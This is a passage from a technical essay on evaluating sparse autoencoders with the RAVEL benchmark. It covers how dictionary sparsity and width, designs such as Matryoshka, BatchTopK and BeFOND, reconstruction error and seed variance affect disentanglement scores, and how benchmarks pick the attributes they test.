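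Reconstruction damage also explains little of the SAE's poor performance in the original RAVEL comparison, at least for some entity types. When Huang and colleagues swapped the latents for a city's longitude, 93.3 per cent of answers about its other attributes stayed the same. If every swap replaced the activation with a decoded vector, reconstruction can't have changed more than about 7 per cent of the answers. The highest share of unchanged answers was 95.3 per cent for physical objects and 93.4 per cent for verbs, but only 80.1 per cent for laureates and 68.9 per cent for occupations. Reconstruction may have done more damage for the last two types, though badly chosen latents could have the same effect.

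Keeping the base's error also has a drawback when a variable is spread over the whole vector. On the four tests for the answer letter in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, neuron masks reach 99 or 100 at their best layer and principal components reach 96 to 100. SAE latents reach 89 and 90 in Gemma-2 and 94 and 99 in Llama-3.1. Even a mask that switches on every latent leaves the base's error in place, whereas switching on every neuron copies the source's vector exactly. In the final layer, that error feeds directly into the prediction.

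An evaluator could test whether this is the cause by treating the reconstruction error as one more feature, which the mask can take from either the base or the source. An empty mask would then return exactly the base activation, and a full mask exactly the source activation. If the best score for SAE latents in Gemma-2 rose from 89 to about 99, the reconstruction error would account for the missing 10 points.

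## Which dictionary is entered and which attributes are tested

An evaluator who has settled the selection rule, the budget, the labels and the site still has to pick an SAE. Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma-2 models, offers at least 40 for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. On one version of the RAVEL test, the worst of these scores 0.591 and the best 0.756. This 16-point range is wider than the 9-point average lead that Mueller and colleagues report for DAS over SAE latents, so an SAE score means little unless the reader knows which SAE produced it.

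### Six sentences per latent, or 244,000 tokens

Huang and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences about the tested entities, or about six sentences per latent. Mueller and colleagues used general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, or about 244,000 tokens per latent, and the wider ones on 8 or 16 billion.

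Training an SAE on sentences about the tested entities could help it, because differences between cities become one of the main patterns in its data. Makelov and colleagues saw a benefit of this kind when they trained SAEs on their task's own prompts. But it could also hurt, because the SAE could learn latents that each identify a single city. The 100,000 sentences cover 400 training cities, which gives 250 sentences per city, and the dictionary is large enough for 40 latents per city. Latents that identify single cities would encode all six attributes at once and would be little use on a city left out of training. We can't tell from the 2024 scores which effect was stronger, because the classifier that chose the latents was a weak selection rule.

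The amount of training text seems to matter less than one might infer from these numbers. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* includes an SAE with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 400 that was trained on only 50 million tokens and scores 0.729. A Gemma Scope SAE of the same width, with an L0 of 445, was trained on 80 times as much text and scores 0.749. The two also differ in design and in how the activations were scaled, so the extra text may not account for all of the 2-point difference. Comparing the kinds of text would require training two SAEs of the same size at the same layer, one on entity sentences and one on general text, and masking both in the same way.

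### L0 matters more than width

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs to compare them, using three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), six target values of L0 from 20 to 640, and the same training text in the same order. Their RAVEL test covers three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). It keeps the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate. They train the mask for two passes over 7,000 examples, half "change" cases and half "keep" cases, and compute the score on 3,000 other examples.

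They found that RAVEL scores generally rise with L0 and are best above 400. That surprised them, since most work on SAEs uses an L0 between 20 and 200, where earlier researchers had found the most interpretable latents.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* gives exact scores for the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12. These are some of the Disentangle scores, with each SAE's L0 in brackets:

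| Latents | Lowest L0 shown | | | | Highest L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.599 (22) | 0.664 (41) | 0.696 (82) | 0.721 (176) | 0.749 (445) |
| 65,000 | 0.647 (21) | 0.677 (38) | 0.704 (72) | 0.735 (141) | 0.749 (297) |
| 131,000 | 0.641 (20) | 0.683 (36) | 0.708 (67) | 0.727 (129) | 0.749 (264) |
| 524,000 | 0.614 (22) | 0.680 (46) | 0.696 (65) | 0.725 (115) | 0.756 (227) |

At a fixed width, raising L0 across the table adds 10 to 15 points. Changing the width makes much less difference, except at the lowest L0, where the narrowest and widest dictionaries do worst. At an L0 between 65 and 82, the four widths are within about a point of one another. Wider dictionaries do seem to need fewer active latents to reach 0.75.

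The Gemma Scope scores on RAVEL do not decline steadily with size, unlike the scores Karvonen and colleagues found when they removed gender latents.

Choosing a dictionary with more readable latents therefore lowers the score. At 16,000 latents, a dictionary with an L0 of 82 scores 5 points lower than one with an L0 of 445, and one with an L0 of 22 scores 15 points lower. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all their tests. They also advise anyone proposing a new design to compare it with others at several values of L0, since a design can look better because its SAEs are less sparse.

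### Why denser dictionaries might score higher

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a very sparse SAE has to represent several concepts with each active latent. If only 20 latents are active for "Paris", the SAE might use one for "French city", and a swap would then change both the country and the language. With 400, it could represent them separately.

Another possible explanation is that this test discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and sparser SAEs usually reconstruct the activation less well. The model may then lose facts about Paris that no swap was supposed to change. Between L0 22 and L0 445, the SAEs with 16,000 latents gain 21 points on Cause and 9 on Isolation. Better reconstruction could raise both scores even if the latents separate the concepts no better.

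The mask can also combine more latents when more are active. A swap can change only latents that are active on at least one of the two cities. That is at most about 44 latents when each city activates 22, and about 890 when each activates 445. This could explain some of the improvement.

Running the same SAEs with the reconstruction error added back would show how much of the rise comes from reconstruction. Counting the latents that each mask selects would show whether the higher scores depend on larger sets. Until someone runs both checks, the trend is a good reason to include a dense SAE in a comparison that tests whether a variable is present, but weak evidence that its latents are cleaner.

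### Matryoshka SAEs

In the usual range of L0, the best design on RAVEL was the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and finally the whole dictionary. If $M$ is the set of group sizes, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Bigl\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{j \le m} f_j d_j \Bigr\rVert_2^2 ,$$

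where $f_j$ is the value of latent $j$ and $d_j$ its decoder direction.

This discourages the absorption described earlier, in which a latent for India fired on Indian cities in place of the latent for Asia. Suppose the Asia latent is in the smallest group and the India latent is not. The smallest group then has to reconstruct Mumbai without the India latent, so switching off the Asia latent for Indian cities would raise the loss.

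At 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on RAVEL, and the basic ReLU design scored below all the others. Above an L0 of 200, the Matryoshka design often had no advantage. In a summary, Karvonen and colleagues add that the Matryoshka design's advantages may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries, and that their tests often showed no clear difference between the designs meant mainly to improve reconstruction.

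The ranking changes if each design may use the L0 that suits it best. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* compares Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens. These are average scores over five training seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds:

| Latents | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
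| 16,000 | 0.729 ± 0.005 (L0 400) | 0.731 ± 0.003 (L0 400) |
| 65,000 | 0.745 ± 0.005 (L0 800) | 0.737 ± 0.004 (L0 400) |
| 131,000 | 0.751 ± 0.003 (L0 600) | 0.739 ± 0.002 (L0 400) |
| 524,000 | 0.748 ± 0.004 (L0 800) | 0.743 ± 0.003 (L0 400) |

BatchTopK leads by only about a point at every width except the smallest. This is consistent with Karvonen and colleagues, who found the Matryoshka design ahead on SAEs much sparser than any of these. An evaluator who must keep L0 below 200 should probably enter a Matryoshka SAE, but there is little reason to prefer one without that limit.

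### From 27 points behind to 4

The same paper introduces BeFOND, a design without an encoder. An ordinary encoder computes most kinds of latent from one fixed projection of the activation, so a latent can switch on because of evidence that another latent already explains. BeFOND instead finds the latent values through repeated updates, ten in this test. A latent that accounts for part of the activation lowers the evidence for other latents with overlapping directions. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns, so that it doesn't learn rare concepts more slowly than common ones.

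The supervised reference of Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.87 at this layer, but its lead depends heavily on which dictionary stands for SAEs:

| Dictionary | Disentangle | Points below 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents, L0 22 | 0.599 | 27 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents, L0 82 | 0.696 | 17 |
| Gemma Scope, 524,000 latents, L0 227 | 0.756 | 11 |
| BeFOND, 16,000 latents | 0.786 | 8 |
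| BeFOND, 524,000 latents | 0.827 | 4 |

The last two rows come from the team that designed BeFOND, whose paper appeared only this month, so these results need an independent check. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. Repeated updates alone don't seem to be enough, because another iterative method in the comparison scored only 0.685 at 524,000 latents.

More tuning might also raise the reference's score. Karvonen and colleagues trained the reference for ten passes, against two for the SAE masks, because it has more parameters, and they judged by eye when it had converged. Even so, a 4-point gap would be much smaller than the SAE deficits in the benchmarks described so far, and the dictionary was trained without labels.

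BeFOND improves by 4 points when the dictionary grows from 16,000 latents to 524,000, even though its mask is trained on the same 7,000 examples and could miss the good latents among so many. A mask trained on 7,000 examples can therefore make use of a very wide dictionary.

### How large a difference has to be

Scores vary when an evaluator repeats the test on the same SAE, and vary more when somebody trains the SAE again from a new seed. Chanin gives a rule for comparing two scores from one run each. If $s$ is the standard deviation over five runs, the difference should exceed

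$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s .$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores vary. The factor $t_{0.025,\,4}$, about 2.78, comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty from estimating $s$ from only five runs.

Chanin applies the rule to repeated tests of one SAE. It can also be applied to retraining, as in the last three rows here:

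| What varies | $s$ | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated test, Gemma Scope, 65,000 latents | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Repeated test, Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Retraining, BatchTopK, 131,000 latents, L0 600 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Retraining, BatchTopK, 16,000 latents, L0 400 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Retraining, BatchTopK, 16,000 latents, another L0 | 0.009 | 0.035 |

In the last row, the SAE's average score over five seeds is 0.717. Two designs whose scores vary that much across seeds, trained once each, would have to differ by 3.5 points before the difference was evidence about the designs. With five seeds each, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1.3 points. Both thresholds are rough, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate from five runs.

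The effect of L0 easily passes this test, but the differences between widths at an L0 of about 70 do not. Mueller and colleagues find that SAE latents trail neurons by 3 points. This figure is an average over many layers, each with its own separately trained SAE, so chance variation in any one training run matters less. The same gap from a single dictionary would be doubtful. The Matryoshka lead is similarly more convincing because it holds across a range of L0 values instead of just one.

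Small changes to a design are much harder to judge. Chanin's audit included four variants of the Matryoshka SAE. Among these, the choice of variant accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in Disentangle, the seed for 26 per cent, and changes between checkpoints during training for the remaining 49 per cent, some of which was real improvement. For Cause, the variant accounted for only 2 per cent, and a different variant scored highest with each seed.

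RAVEL still did better in the audit than two other tests on which Matryoshka SAEs also scored best. On artificial activations whose true features are known, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on the zeroing test that removes gender from a profession classifier. Scores on the other zeroing test, which uses separate classes, had almost no correlation with dictionary quality at the test's usual setting. Chanin recommends using neither. Karvonen and colleagues counted both among the five of eight tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so that count overstates the evidence for them.

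RAVEL had no such check against known features, so its low noise shows that the score is repeatable but not that it measures what it is meant to.

### What a shuffled dictionary scores

Chanin did put two of the damaged dictionaries described earlier through the RAVEL test on a real model, using a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. The results partly answer the question of how much of an SAE's score comes from the mask. The table also includes a test of how well a language model can describe latents and predict from the descriptions when they will be active:

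| Dictionary | RAVEL Disentangle | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.697 | 0.790 |
| Decoder directions shuffled among latents | 0.290 | 0.790 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.291 | 0.694 |

Under this protocol, then, a mask can't score well with just any dictionary. But both damaged versions score far below 0.50, the expected score for swapping nothing, probably because the test inserts the decoded vector and drops the reconstruction error. With a shuffled decoder, that vector is unrelated to the original activation, so most of the model's information about the city is lost before the mask swaps anything. Part of the intact SAE's 41-point lead therefore comes from its working reconstruction.

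Keeping the error would make this a fairer control, because a shuffled dictionary could then score above the empty swap only through how the mask uses its directions. It would also make the control relevant to the results of Mueller and colleagues, who keep the error.

### Attributes that no method separated

The choice of attributes can also change the gap. Huang and colleagues found that none of their five supervised methods separated a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. If the model stores such a pair together, no dictionary could separate the two, and part of any SAE's shortfall is due to the model.

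Their scores on new cities are consistent with this. MDAS does worst on exactly these four difficult attributes, and its lead over the SAE averages 17 points on them and 29 on the other two. Mueller and colleagues' results show a weaker form of the same pattern, with DAS leading SAE latents by 11 points on continent and by 8 or 9 on country and language. A benchmark made up of inseparable attributes would understate the gap between SAEs and supervised methods.

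One such pair lowers the best possible Disentangle score more when the test includes fewer attributes. If changing the country always changed the language too, the best possible score would be 0.90 in the 2024 comparison, which tests six city attributes, but only 0.75 in the later benchmarks, which test three. The actual limits would be somewhat higher because some pairs of cities share a language.

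The failure of the five methods is limited evidence, because all five edited the same token and swapped either neurons or a linear subspace. The entries in the 2025 shared task later did much better than plain DAS on both country and language in Llama-3.1, so at least some of the difficulty on that model came from the method or its training.

A method may also fail to separate country from language because of its training pairs. If most pairs of cities that differ in country also differ in language, the method gets few examples that distinguish the two. An evaluator could add pairs like Geneva and Lyon, which share a language but not a country, and Geneva and Zurich, which share a country but not a language. If DAS then separates the attributes on new cities, the model already represented them separately. Latitude and longitude need another explanation, since neither predicts the other. The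 model might store a city's location as a single item, or use the same features to produce either coordinate.

In the meantime, evaluators can report Isolation for each pair of attributes beside the best supervised result for that pair. This would distinguish failures that every method shares, such as changing the language when editing the country, from failures specific to an SAE, such as changing the continent with the same edit.

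### Do named attributes favour trained methods?

DAS can be trained on whatever attribute the evaluator names, which gives it an advantage over an SAE on any list of attributes drawn up by people. This advantage can't explain why SAE latents score below neurons in the results of Mueller and colleagues, because neurons weren't built to match a list of attributes either, and the evaluation applies the same mask to them.

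A less obvious bias can arise when a benchmark drops attributes. Dropping those that no method can find is sensible, since they can't be used to rank methods. But the methods used to test whether an attribute can be found are usually supervised, so the attributes that remain are the ones on which supervised methods do well. The effect could be large. On new entities, for instance, MDAS led the SAE by about 21 points on cities but hardly at all on verbs. The RAVEL task of Mueller and colleagues has only cities. They may have chosen cities for other reasons, but cities are the entity type with the biggest supervised lead.

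A short list of attributes also leaves most of a dictionary unexamined. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled concepts cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents. Testing six attributes can't show much about 65,000 latents, though it may be enough to show whether a user will find those six.

### Letting the dictionary propose the variables

An alternative is to test attributes drawn from the SAE's latents. Suppose a language model describes one latent as "cities with a major port". A RAVEL-style test of this latent would need questions that the model under study answers reliably, such as whether Marseille has a major port, and other attributes that a swap should not change. An evaluator could then swap the latent's value between Marseille and Madrid and see whether the answers change.

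The swap is essential because the description score depends only on when a latent is active. In Chanin's control, shuffling the decoder left that score at 0.790. A dictionary's latents could therefore be well described yet have no matching effect on the model. Even random weights scored 0.694, so a good description is weak evidence that the SAE has learned a meaningful variable.

The labels would have to come from outside the SAE. If "port city" means any city on which the latent is active, the latent detects port cities perfectly by definition, and the other methods have to reproduce its mistakes to match it. The evaluator should also pick the latents at random before seeing any scores, and report how many led to a usable test. Many latents probably track things like punctuation or word endings, which questions of this kind could not test, and leaving them out without saying so would make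 the dictionary look better than it is.

Variables that an SAE proposes would favour that SAE, much as variables that people choose may favour DAS. One remedy is to take proposals from several sources and test every method on all of them. Here is what the results might look like, with invented scores and two SAEs that differ only in their training seed:

| Source of the variables | SAE A | SAE B | DAS |
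|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| SAE B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| People | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Each SAE scores about 13 points higher on the variables it proposed than on those the other SAE proposed, and it scores no higher on the other's variables than on the human-named ones. One would conclude that most of its success is specific to one training run. If both SAEs instead scored 0.80 on each other's variables and 0.65 on the human-named ones, the complaint about human-named variables would have real support, because the two dictionaries would agree on variables that people had missed.

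The first pattern may be more likely. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 per cent of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE with a different seed. The test would therefore need several seeds per design, and DAS would need new labels for every candidate variable from any seed.
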